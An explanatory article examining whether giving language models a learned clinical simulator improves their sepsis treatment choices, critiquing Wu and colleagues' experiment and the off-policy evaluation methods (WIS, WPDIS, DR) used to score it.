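# Why access to a simulator does not by itself improve a language model's decisions

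## Simulators, world models and planning

A simulator here means any program that forecasts what would follow from a given action in a given situation. Planning with a simulator means forecasting the results of several possible actions before taking one. Chess programs have long chosen moves this way, and planners in logistics and chemistry do the same.

More recently, researchers have given simulators to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text, and they can now carry out tasks with many steps. A language model may describe a blood-pressure drug correctly and still estimate badly how far one dose will raise a particular patient's pressure. A simulator can supply that estimate, but in two studies access to a simulator did not reliably improve the models' decisions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage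 World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on games, robot tasks and visual puzzles. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection.

### The planning loop

Most work on decisions made in sequence uses a framework called the Markov decision process. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets it out in its usual form. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard. An *action* is something the decision-maker can do in that state. The *transition* is the rule that leads from a state and an action to the next state. Outside games, the transition usually involves chance, so the same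 action in the same state can lead to different next states.

A *reward* is a number that scores what has just happened. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, which often differs from collecting the most at the next step. In chess, a win might earn +1 and a loss −1, with every move before the last earning nothing. Planners commonly add up the rewards as r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + ..., where γ, the discount factor, is at most 1. A γ closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight.

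A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. A language model that reads a description of the state and names an action acts as a policy, even though nobody has written the rule down. The *horizon* is the number of future steps that a forecast or plan covers.

With s for the current state and W for the simulator, the loop runs as follows:

1. The decision-maker proposes M candidate actions, a1 to aM.
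2. For each candidate ai, the simulator returns a forecast, yi = W(s, ai).
3. The policy π takes in the state and all the pairs of action and forecast, and picks the action to carry out: a = π(s, (a1, y1), …, (aM, yM)).

The real environment then moves to a new state and the loop starts again. Wu and colleagues call this procedure "propose–simulate–refine". In the refine step, the policy does not have to pick one of the candidates or give the forecasts any weight.

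A simulator can forecast only the state after one action, or it can use that forecast as the starting point for the next. A chain of such forecasts is a *rollout*. Rollouts cover more steps, but an error in an early step carries into every later one. If the simulator forecasts only one step, the policy has to account for anything that happens later. If the policy instead ignores later steps and takes the action with the best immediate result, its choice is *greedy*.

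### Where the forecasts come from

An *exact simulator* returns what the real environment would return. For their games and robot tasks, Qian and colleagues made one by copying the environment in its current state and trying the proposed action in the copy. This works when the environment is a computer program, but a patient, for example, can't be copied.

A *world model* is a simulator that learns from data, so it is only approximately right. World models vary widely in what they return. Wu and colleagues trained one on the records of about 20,000 stays in intensive care, and it returns vital signs and laboratory values. For questions about pictures, Qian and colleagues used a video generator that produces images from the language model's written instructions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many world models that return text, such as a description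 of the web page that would appear after a click. Some of these are language models trained further on records of states, actions and results. Others are ordinary programs that a language model has written, such as the rules of a game in Python. Such a program gives the same answer every time and people can inspect it, which suits domains with fixed rules but does little for open-ended ones.

In *self-simulation*, the language model that makes the decision also writes the forecast, so it needs no separate simulator. For example, WebDreamer, one of the systems in the survey by Li and colleagues, prompts a language model to describe what each candidate click would lead to and then pick the best one. Because the forecast and the choice rely on the same learned knowledge, a gap in that knowledge is likely to affect both.

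### Who runs the simulator

Experimenters also differ in how much they let the language model decide. Under *optional* access, the model knows that a simulator exists and decides at each step whether to use it. In Qian and colleagues' formulation, the model chooses an action and whether to apply it in the real environment or the simulator. A simulated step leaves the real state unchanged, and its result goes into the same record as the real observations. Simulated and real steps also count towards the same limit, so each simulated step leaves one fewer for the real environment.

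Under *compulsory* access, the instructions require the model to simulate before it acts, but the model still decides which actions to test and how to interpret the results. Qian and colleagues compare both arrangements with a baseline in which the model is never told that a simulator exists.

In the remaining arrangement, an ordinary *search program* runs the simulator, selects which possibilities to explore further and combines the results. It calls the language model only for particular jobs, such as suggesting actions or judging how promising a position is. RAP, another system that Li and colleagues describe, uses one language model both to forecast states and to propose steps, within a search algorithm that keeps track of the results. Simpler versions use a fixed scoring rule to compare one-step forecasts and choose the best. In all of these systems, the language model has only partial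 control over step 3, or none, so their results are weak evidence about how well a language model would use a simulator that it controls itself.

### Sepsis treatment as an example

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, so tissues receive too little blood. Doctors treat the low pressure with intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and with *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes the main international guideline, suggests giving fluids first, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low.

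Doctors judge the effect by watching *mean arterial pressure* (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The guideline recommends an initial target of 65 mmHg over higher targets, and suggests 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or more. Doctors also measure *lactate*, whose level in the blood tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. Lactate is an imperfect signal because it can rise for other reasons while blood pressure and urine output are normal, according to the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*. The *SOFA score* (sequential organ failure assessment) is a broader measure. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, it gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, nervous system and kidneys. Higher scores are worse, and the maximum is 24.

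This fits the vocabulary of planning fairly well. In Wu and colleagues' version, the state is 42 variables describing the patient. Every four hours, an action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, for 25 possible treatments. Rewards along the way are for falling lactate and improving organ function, and the final reward is for survival.

Sepsis is a hard test because the quickest improvement to produce, a higher mean arterial pressure (MAP), is a poor guide to the outcome. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) describes MAP as the pressure that drives blood through tissue. Organs such as the brain and kidneys can regulate their own blood flow until MAP drops below a threshold, after which flow depends directly on the pressure. Raising a MAP of 50 can therefore matter a great deal, while raising it from 70 to 85 probably helps much less. The treatment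 carries risks at any MAP. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs or contribute to kidney failure, and high doses of vasopressor can disturb the heart's rhythm.

The clinical evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. *Impact of Elevated Blood Pressure Targets on Splanchnic Ischemia and Mortality* (Cisneros, Ortiz Caviedes and colleagues, 2026) pooled three trials and found that 44.4% of patients with a higher mean arterial pressure target died within 90 days, against 38.8% with a standard target. Chance could explain that difference, and some groups, such as people with long-standing high blood pressure, may do better with a higher target. But there was no clear benefit to justify the extra drug exposure. Timing matters for a planner because blood pressure can respond within a single four-hour step, whereas damage to the lungs or kidneys may appear several steps later. A one-step forecast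 can therefore show most of the benefit of an aggressive dose and little of its harm.

### Search algorithms and language models

Planning with an approximate simulator can work extremely well, and the best-known demonstration comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go using an exact simulator, the rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which matched AlphaZero without being given the rules, by learning a world model from play. This success may not carry over to a language model with a decent world model, because of how MuZero uses its forecasts.

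Before each move in a board game, MuZero runs 800 simulations (50 in Atari video games). Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play through a growing tree of possibilities. At every branch, the search scores each move by adding its average result so far to a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves the trained network rates as promising, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The search therefore concentrates on good moves without abandoning the others too early.

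When a line of play reaches a move that the search has not yet tried, the network forecasts the immediate reward, the next state and a *value* v, which is an estimate of all the reward still to come. Older search programs got this last number by playing random moves from that point on, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes. For a line three steps long, the score is

G = r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + γ³·v

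The program then updates the average for every move along the line. If a move had an average of Q after N visits, its new average is (N·Q + G) / (N + 1), where G is now measured from that move onwards. When the search ends, MuZero favours the moves it visited most.

This procedure works largely because of v and the averaging. With v, even a short rollout includes an estimate of how the rest of the game will go, and training has fitted that estimate to the results of a very large number of games. Averaging limits the damage from any single bad forecast because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, though errors in the same direction do not. The world model was also trained together with the search. MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and good moves, which are exactly the quantities the search needs.

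A language model with a simulator is in a different position. In the set-up of Wu and colleagues it can request forecasts for at most three treatments at a time, and the answer arrives as text. They print an example for a 76-year-old man on no vasopressor, with three doses of fluid under consideration. Part of what the language model received looks like this:

| | Now | Forecast, low fluid | Forecast, medium fluid | Forecast, very high fluid |
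|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (mmHg) | 69.8 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 82.6 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Urine (mL in 4 hours) | 600 | 55.6 | 1,719.3 | 679.3 |

The text contains nothing that corresponds to v. Wu and colleagues' world model has a component that estimates the risk of death within 90 days, but the forecast in this example lists only vital signs, laboratory values and urine output four hours ahead. It also gives no margin of error. As the dose rises, the forecast for urine output climbs thirtyfold and then falls by more than half. This looks more like noise than physiology, but the reader has to work that out without help.

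The language model must use judgement, where MuZero uses arithmetic, to turn a handful of short-term numbers into a view about survival and to decide how far to trust each of them. It has broad medical knowledge that MuZero lacks, including knowledge of the guidelines, and that may be enough in many cases. The missing value estimate hardly matters for tasks in which the forecast itself shows whether the goal has been reached. But MuZero's record is evidence for a whole system, of which the simulator is one part, and it doesn't show how much the simulator would help a different decision-maker.

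### Where the loop can fail

A bad decision can come from several steps in this loop, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the decision alone. The problem may start when the model decides what to simulate. If using the simulator is optional, a language model may never call it, or may call it only for similar actions. Even accurate forecasts cannot help the model choose an action that was never proposed.

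Reading the simulator's output is a separate skill. The model may treat a noisy number as exact, overlook the one relevant line among twenty, or later mistake a simulated result for a real event. Even a model that reads every forecast correctly can still choose badly if it picks the option with the best short-term forecast, or ignores the forecasts and keeps its first idea.

Finally, the *simulator* may be wrong. The size of the error matters less than its effect on the ranking of the actions. In an example adapted from Yang and colleagues, action A is worth 80 and action B is worth 100. A simulator that estimates A at 200 and B at 250 is far off on both, but it still leads to the right choice, B. One that estimates A at 70 and B at 60 is much closer on both but leads to the wrong choice. An error that can change which action looks best is a *decision-relevant error*, and a simulator's average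 accuracy is a poor guide to how often it makes one.

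## A test with a sepsis simulator

Wu and colleagues' May 2026 study is mainly about training an agent, SepsisAgent, to use a simulator when choosing sepsis treatments. They first checked whether the training was necessary. They gave the simulator to three existing language models, with no training in its use, and compared the treatments each model chose with and without it. With the simulator, one model's main score halved, another model improved on most measures, and the third improved on some and got worse on others.

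### Patients and treatments

The patients come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised hospital records. Wu and colleagues selected adults in intensive care who had a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. They excluded stays shorter than 24 hours, so the data under-represent patients who died or recovered very quickly. In 6,646 of the remaining 20,092 stays (33%), the patient died within 90 days.

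In their review *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note that the database's records come from a single centre. They also warn of confounding by indication. Sicker patients receive more treatment, so the treatment can appear to cause the bad outcomes that follow it.

Wu and colleagues prepared the records much as was done for the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis system from Imperial College London. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, that system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests a dose of fluid and of vasopressor. Wu and colleagues kept the four-hour steps but described the patient with 42 separate variables. These include age, weight, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen levels, urine output, whether the patient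 is on a ventilator, and many blood tests. The average stay lasts about 12 steps, or two days.

Each step condenses four hours into one set of numbers. Blood pressure and most other vital signs are averages, so a patient who spends half an hour at a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 50 and the rest of the step at 70 has a recorded MAP of 67.5, above the target of 65. Blood test values are the latest available results, even if they come from an earlier step.

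The levels of fluid and vasopressor range from "none" to "very high". Wu and colleagues put different drugs on one scale by converting each vasopressor dose to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor. They weighted fluids by how much they expand blood volume, so concentrated albumin counts five times as much as ordinary saline.

### The world model

The world model is a small recurrent neural network with two layers. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, which here consists of 128 numbers. The model reads up to 48 hours of the patient's history together with a proposed treatment. It then forecasts whether the patient will be on a ventilator four hours later, along with a mean and a standard deviation for each changing measurement. It uses the same summary to estimate the patient's risk of death within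 90 days.

Wu and colleagues compared four networks for the job:

| Network | Average error in patient state | Ventilation (AUC) | 90-day death (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.292 | 0.951 | 0.821 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.299 | 0.940 | 0.805 |
| GRU, 8 layers (recurrent) | 0.308 | 0.949 | 0.810 |
| GRU, 2 layers (recurrent), their choice | 0.316 | 0.942 | 0.804 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. An AUC of 0.804 is respectable, and means that given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the network assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time. The network they chose has the largest error in patient state of the four, though the differences are small. They preferred it because it was simple and because the agent they trained with it already beat the other methods on most measures.

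The error of 0.316 is harder to interpret because it is on a normalised scale and averages measurements that vary widely within four hours with others that barely change. Many blood values are the previous result carried forward, so a forecast of "no change" would often be exactly right. Wu and colleagues don't compare the network with that forecast, so it is difficult to tell how much the network has learned about treatment.

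All of these figures also measure accuracy on the treatments that doctors actually gave. A planner needs to know how the forecast changes when the dose changes, and a network can get this wrong even if it is accurate on the recorded treatments. *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency* (2026) describes a direct test, which makes two forecasts from the same history, changing only one part of the planned action, and checks whether the result moves in the direction that experts know to be right. For sepsis, the test could raise the vasopressor level and check that the forecast MAP rises. Fan and colleagues report a study in which the forecasters with the lowest error did no better than chance on this kind of test in four of five datasets. The accuracy figures above can't rule out the same failure in sepsis, which is plausible because a network could learn from confounded hospital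 records that high doses go with low pressure.

The world model also seems to have produced two quite different answers for the same patient and dose, which may explain the erratic urine forecasts for the 76-year-old man whose example Wu and colleagues print at length. The trained agent requests a forecast for very high fluid, and the result includes a heart rate of 82 and a lactate of 1.3. The agent then orders that treatment, and the next update gives a heart rate of 54 and a lactate of 1.8. This update is not from the hospital record, because it describes the response to a dose that the agent chose and includes a negative level of a liver enzyme, which is impossible in a real patient.

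The most likely explanation is that the simulator draws each measurement separately and at random from a range of plausible values, instead of reporting the mean of its forecast. That would also explain why the forecast for medium fluid combines a systolic pressure of 105 and a diastolic pressure of 39 with a MAP of 81. The usual rule of thumb (diastolic pressure plus a third of the gap between the two) gives a MAP of about 61, which is below the treatment target rather than above it. If so, a model that compares three candidate doses is partly comparing three random draws, and the text it receives includes no warning of this.

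### The three conditions

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and o3, both from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash. The test set was 725 stays that they had held back from training. Each model chose treatments under three conditions:

- on its own, from the description of the patient;
- with the world model, which it could consult before choosing;
- with the world model and written advice from the sepsis guidelines.

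The agent in the printed example can simulate three treatments per request and make a few requests per decision, so it can see forecasts for only some of the 25 options. The prompt also lets it prescribe without simulating anything. The untrained models followed the same protocol, and their scores don't show how often they used the simulator or which treatments they simulated.

The guideline rules come from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline. In brief, they are to start treatment immediately, give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram within three hours if tissues aren't getting enough blood, start vasopressors if MAP stays below 65 after enough fluid, and aim for a MAP of 65 at first rather than higher.

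These rules are slightly out of date. The 2026 edition sets a lower target for older patients, which would apply to a large share of the patients in the records, since the average age is 62 for survivors and 68 for those who died.

The version in the printed prompts also differs from the guideline in places. It reduces the fluid rule to "at least low-level" fluid, which is probably far less than the 2.4 litres that the original rule implies for an 80 kg patient. Under its definition, a patient is in septic shock only if they are on vasopressors and have both a MAP below 65 and a lactate above 2. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the more usual description, that shock is the stage at which fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure and the patient needs vasopressors. A patient whose MAP is 70 only because of vasopressors is still in shock by that description, but not by the prompt's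 definition.

### How they scored the choices

Three of the scores, DR, WIS and WPDIS, use hospital records in different ways to estimate how much reward a model's choices would earn. Higher scores are better. Most of the reward depends on survival, with +15 if the patient lives and −15 if the patient dies.

*Guideline adherence* is the percentage of recommended treatments that satisfy the guideline rules. The models receive these same rules as advice in the third condition, so a rise in adherence there may show only that a model follows instructions. Adherence is also not the same as good treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review about the US quality measure for sepsis care, finds limited evidence for some of the steps the measure requires and reports that recent trials have not settled whether patients do better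 with more or less fluid early on.

*Unsafe doses* are rarer and more extreme. Wu and colleagues count two kinds:

- *Underdosing*: MAP is below 55, and the model gives no vasopressor and little or no fluid.
- *Overdosing*: MAP is above 95, and the model still gives vasopressor at the top level. (Their formula requires a dose above "high", which leaves only "very high", although their text just says a high dose.)

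They adapted these rules from *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), in which Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four clinical hazards to check the safety of the AI Clinician.

Neither rule covers giving too much fluid. In the printed example, the trained agent orders very high fluid at the start and is still ordering it at hour 48, when the man's MAP is 86.5 and his lactate is a normal 1.2. His urine output has fallen from 600 mL to 185 mL per four hours. Many doctors would worry about fluid overload at that point, but the order would not count as unsafe. A low rate of unsafe doses therefore shows only that two kinds of error are rare.

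### What happened

With the world model alone, Gemini-3-Flash's DR score fell from 8.17 to 4.05, o3 improved on most measures, and GPT-4.1-mini's results were mixed. Overdosing rose for all three, though only slightly for two of them.

Adding guideline advice changed the results again. The table compares each model alone with the same model given both the world model and the advice. The first row shows the score for the treatments doctors gave.

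| | DR | WIS | WPDIS | Guideline adherence (%) | Underdosing (%) | Overdosing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 94.76 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| o3 alone | 8.32 | 9.17 | 20.38 | 90.55 | 0.72 | 1.57 |
| o3, world model and advice | 9.46 | 10.27 | 22.95 | 96.91 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 6.13 | 6.59 | 10.82 | 80.59 | 0.66 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, world model and advice | 7.32 | 5.21 | 17.09 | 94.00 | 0.58 | 1.60 |
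| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 8.17 | 9.09 | 13.98 | 96.43 | 1.19 | 2.58 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, world model and advice | 4.49 | 7.78 | 12.24 | 95.16 | 0.78 | 1.16 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that access to the world model alone gives "inconsistent" performance. That word fits the results better than "harmful" would, because only one model had a large fall in DR, and o3 seems to have gained something from the forecasts even without advice. The only change common to all three models was a rise in overdosing, and for two of them the rise was too small to support a firm conclusion.

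The advice seems to have corrected the overdosing. In the third condition all three models overdosed less than they had on their own, and o3 came close to the doctors' rate. But Gemini-3-Flash's DR score recovered only from 4.05 to 4.49. Extreme vasopressor doses can't be the main reason the score fell, because they make up one or two percent of decisions and Gemini-3-Flash gave fewer than half as many in the third condition as it had on its own. Either its more ordinary choices also changed, or the DR score is unreliable here.

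Before they had a simulator, the models also gave extreme overdoses at roughly 8 to 14 times the doctors' rate, though the absolute numbers are modest. If the test stays are of average length, they contain about 8,400 decisions. o3's overdosing fell from around 130 of these to around 20, and its underdosing from about 60 to about 8.

### A misleading label

Wu and colleagues later compare their trained agent with the same three untrained models, which they label "+ WM", for "world model". They say this comparison separates the effect of training from the effect of access to the simulator alone. But the figures in the "+ WM" rows come from the condition that also included guideline advice.

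In the access experiment, overdosing went up in all three models when they had the simulator and no advice. Read alone, the later table appears to show that a simulator makes language models safer, because overdosing is lower in every "+ WM" row than in the row for the same model without the simulator. That table also can't show what access alone does to guideline adherence, because GPT-4.1-mini's rise from 81% to 94% came after it had received the guideline rules.

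The experiment also lacks a fourth condition, in which the models get the advice but no world model. Without it, we can't tell whether the simulator adds anything for a model that already has the guidelines. A hospital would care most about this comparison, because it could put the guidelines in the prompt at almost no cost. o3 did better on every measure in the third condition than it did alone, but the advice might have produced most of that improvement without any simulation.

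### How far to trust the differences

Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and there are reasons to think they are wide. Gemini-3-Pro, which they tested without a simulator, has a DR of 5.84, well below the 8.17 of the smaller Gemini-3-Flash. On WPDIS, Pro scores higher, with 19.68 to Flash's 13.98. If two related models can differ this much in both directions without a simulator, a change of one or two points after adding one is weak evidence that the simulator had an effect. GPT-4.1-mini's WPDIS score is also identical to the doctors', at 10.82. This may be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, the model's largest apparent gain is wrong.

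*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Pei, Bo and colleagues scored several ways of choosing sepsis treatments on 500 patients from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. They also used a DR score, with +1 for survival and −1 for death. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model that they had not trained further, the 95% interval ran from −0.28 to 1.01, which is about 65% as wide as the distance between death and survival. Gemini-3-Flash's fall of 4.12 is about 14% of the same distance on Wu and colleagues' scale. The comparison is rough because the two studies calculate the score differently, but it suggests that chance could account for much, perhaps all, of the fall.

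The two studies also disagree about how good untrained models are. Wu and colleagues score a version of Qwen3-4B at 7.79 on DR, well above the doctors' 5.06. Pei and colleagues score theirs at 0.18, below the 0.67 they estimate for the doctors' usual practice, and it also does worse under a second method of estimation. The records, rewards and exact models all differ, and the interval for the difference in DR includes zero. Still, it would be surprising if a small general-purpose model treated sepsis better than intensive-care doctors, and the conflict is a reason to doubt Wu and colleagues' scores. Pei and colleagues also raise a more basic objection that applies to any study of this kind. These scores require the probability that a policy would choose each treatment, and a written recommendation doesn't include that probability.

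As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the three-condition comparison. The closest to an outside assessment is the review by Fan and colleagues, which lists SepsisAgent among recent work and places it at the highest of their four capability levels, for systems that use simulations to plan. They stress that this level describes what a system attempts, and that good evidence for it would include staged tests on new patients. SepsisAgent has so far been tested only on past records and in simulation.

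The models tested are also dated. OpenAI released GPT-4.1-mini and o3 in April 2025, and Google released Gemini-3-Flash that December. All three are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at noticing that a forecast is noisy or incomplete. But Gemini-3-Flash, the newest of the three, had the largest fall, while o3, which reasons at length before answering, gained the most. With only one model of each kind, the experiment can't show whether the longer reasoning explains the difference.

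## Scoring treatment decisions without treating patients

The models in the sepsis study did not treat patients. The records of the 725 test stays show what doctors did and how each patient fared, but not what would have happened under the doses that o3 or Gemini-3-Flash chose. The study therefore uses *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how well a policy would do from records of decisions that others made. Its methods give more weight to records in which doctors acted as the new policy would have.

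### Where the weights come from

Suppose 100 patients arrive in the same condition, and doctors give 80 of them a low dose and 20 a high dose. A new policy would choose the low dose with probability 0.4 and the high dose with probability 0.6. We can estimate its results by counting each low-dose patient 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times and each high-dose patient 0.6/0.2 = 3 times. The reweighted group contains 40 low doses and 60 high doses, the mix the new policy would have produced.

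A hospital stay involves many decisions. The probability of a whole stay is the probability of each action multiplied by the probability of each change in the patient's condition. Those changes depend on the dose but not on who chose it, so they cancel when we divide the new policy's probability by the doctors'. This leaves only the action probabilities:

ρ = [πe(a1|s1) / πb(a1|s1)] × … × [πe(aT|sT) / πb(aT|sT)]

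Here πe is the new policy, πb is the doctors' policy, and ρ is the *importance weight* of the stay.

Because of the cancellation, the method needs no model of the disease, but doctors must sometimes have chosen each action that the new policy would choose, since an untried treatment leaves no records to reweight. The recorded state must also include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. If doctors withheld fluid from patients who looked frail, and the records don't mention frailty, the method will compare different kinds of patient as if they were alike. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can confirm that the records include all of these influences.

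### How a few stays can decide the score

Suppose doctors chose each recorded action with probability 0.5, and the new policy would choose it with probability 0.9. The ratio at each step is 1.8, so the weight for a 12-step stay is 1.8^12, or about 1,157. If the policy instead gives the recorded action a probability of 0.1 at just one step, the weight falls to about 129.

If every decision is a choice between two options, 725 such stays would on average divide up like this:

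| Steps where the policy favours a different action | Weight of each stay | Expected number of stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,157 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 129 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 39 |
| 4 or more | below 0.2 | 672 |

About 93% of the patients barely affect the weighted average. Roughly one sample in six would include a perfect match, and that one patient would then carry about 70% of the total weight. With survival scored as +15 and death as −15, the average would be about 21 points higher if that patient lived than if they died.

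The *effective sample size* measures this concentration:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each stay. If all n stays have equal weight, the ESS is n. If one stay dominates, it is close to 1. In the example it is about 7 without a perfect match and about 2 with one.

Real evaluations can also depend on very few patients. Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, against 13 for all patients, so they weren't typical. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.2%, well below the common rule of thumb of at least 10%.

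The closest comparison to the sepsis study is the untrained Qwen3-4B that Pei and colleagues scored, which had an effective sample size (ESS) of 2.1 out of 500. Even a small network they trained only to copy doctors had an ESS of only 2.46, because slight differences at each step multiply over a hospital stay. Their own system had an ESS of 1.9, yet the 95% interval for its score was fairly narrow, from 0.76 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. They calculated the interval by resampling patients while holding the fitted models fixed, so it leaves out error in those models.

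### The three estimators

The simplest estimate multiplies each stay's total reward by its weight and averages over all stays. It is right on average but varies enormously from sample to sample. Gottesman and colleagues got estimates many orders of magnitude too large on a scale from −100 to 100. Wu and colleagues use three estimators that reduce this variation, mostly by accepting some bias.

**Weighted importance sampling (WIS)** divides by the total weight instead of the number of stays:

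WIS = Σi ρi·Gi / Σi ρi

where Gi is the total discounted reward in stay i. The result is a weighted average of what real patients experienced, so it can't leave the range of their rewards. It can still depend almost entirely on two of them.

**Weighted per-decision importance sampling (WPDIS)** weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point. A disagreement on the second day then doesn't affect the credit for a fall in lactate on the first:

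WPDIS = Σt γ^t · (Σi ρi,t·ri,t / Σi ρi,t)

where ρi,t is the product of the ratios up to step t. This helps less in sepsis than in many other problems, because most of the reward arrives at the end of the stay.

The version that Wu and colleagues print also seems to inflate the scores, because at each step it averages only over the stays still in progress. Suppose two patients survive and each receive a reward of 15, one leaving after the first step and the other after the second. The average reward is 7.5 at the first step, when both patients are counted, and 15 at the second, when only one remains. The total is 22.5, which is more than either patient received. Keeping finished stays in the average with a reward of zero avoids this.

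The doctors' own scores suggest that this happened in practice. When the policy being tested is the doctors' own, every ratio should be 1 and all three estimators should be close to the patients' actual average. With 33% of patients dying, survival alone contributes about 5.1. The doctors' DR of 5.06 and WIS of 5.27 fit that well, but their WPDIS is 10.82. In a second test on MIMIC-III, their DR was 5.90, their WIS 5.77 and their WPDIS 14.92. So o3's WPDIS of more than 20 is probably on an inflated scale.

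The **doubly robust estimator (DR)** begins with a learned estimate, Q̂(s, a), of the reward still to come after taking action a in state s. It then uses the records to correct that estimate, working backwards from the end of each stay:

DRt = V̂(st) + ρt·(rt + γ·DRt+1 − Q̂(st, at))

Here V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the actions the new policy might choose, and ρt is the ratio for that one step. The bracket measures how far the recorded result differed from the prediction. If Q̂ is accurate, the bracket averages out to zero and errors in the weights do little harm. If the weights are accurate, the correction removes the errors in Q̂. The estimator is called doubly robust because it works if either Q̂ or the weights are accurate.

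When very few stays match, though, DR has little good data for its correction and relies heavily on Q̂, which can be far too optimistic. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, the learned model's estimate of its own policy's value was about 70 on a scale where 50 implied that no patient would die, and some of that overestimate carried over into their weighted version of DR.

Wu and colleagues' printed formula for DR uses the running product of ratios instead of the standard single-step ratio, so it would count the early ratios many times. This is probably a notation error, since scores calculated that way would be very unstable.

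### What this means for the sepsis scores

The three estimators give different answers to the study's main question. This table shows how each score changed when the models gained the world model and nothing else:

| | DR | WIS | WPDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.13 → 7.61 | 6.59 → 6.69 | 10.82 → 9.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.17 → 4.05 | 9.09 → 10.01 | 13.98 → 11.33 |
| o3 | 8.32 → 8.78 | 9.17 → 9.98 | 20.38 → 20.17 |

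With the simulator, WIS rose for all three models and WPDIS fell for all three, so whether the simulator appears to help or harm depends on the estimator. Gemini-3-Flash's DR estimate fell sharply, while its WIS rose by almost a point. The main tables omit confidence intervals and effective sample sizes, and without them there is no good way to decide which estimate to trust.

The scores themselves are as suspicious as the changes in them. All seven language models that Wu and colleagues tested without a simulator or further training outscore the doctors on both DR and WIS. Gottesman and colleagues suggest translating such scores into death rates. If we ignore discounting and small intermediate rewards, a score V on this scale implies a death rate of (1 − V/15)/2. The doctors' 5.06 gives 33%, which matches the real rate. Qwen3-4B's 7.79 gives 24%, which would require preventing more than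 a quarter of the deaths just by changing doses of fluid and vasopressor. The trained SepsisAgent's 10.01 gives 17%, about half the real rate. Trials of different blood-pressure targets and fluid strategies have found no effects close to this size, so most of the apparent advantage is probably an artefact of the scoring.

The figures for extreme overdosing and underdosing are narrow, but they are more trustworthy than the other results because they avoid these problems. Calculating them requires only the patient's recorded state and the dose the model chose, with no estimate of what would have happened next.

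### Finding a language model's action probabilities

Wu and colleagues don't explain how they turned a language model's written orders into the action probabilities that all three estimators need, and the choice of method matters a great deal.

They may have assigned a probability of 1 to the chosen dose and 0 to the other 24. In that case, a single disagreement with the doctor removes a stay from WIS. A model that agreed with the doctor half the time, independently at each step, would match a full 12-step stay only once in 4,096 times, so the score would depend mostly on very short stays.

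Another possibility is to give the chosen dose most of the probability and spread the rest over the others. This keeps more stays, but the choice of how much to spread is arbitrary. In the example above, raising the favoured action's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 makes each disagreement divide the weight by 99 instead of 9.

Asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers would be more principled, but expensive. Wu and colleagues put the cost of Gemini-3-Flash with the world model at about $0.31 per stay, so running the test set a hundred times would cost around $22,500. Even with a hundred answers per stay, a dose that the model chooses once in a thousand times would usually have an estimated probability of zero.

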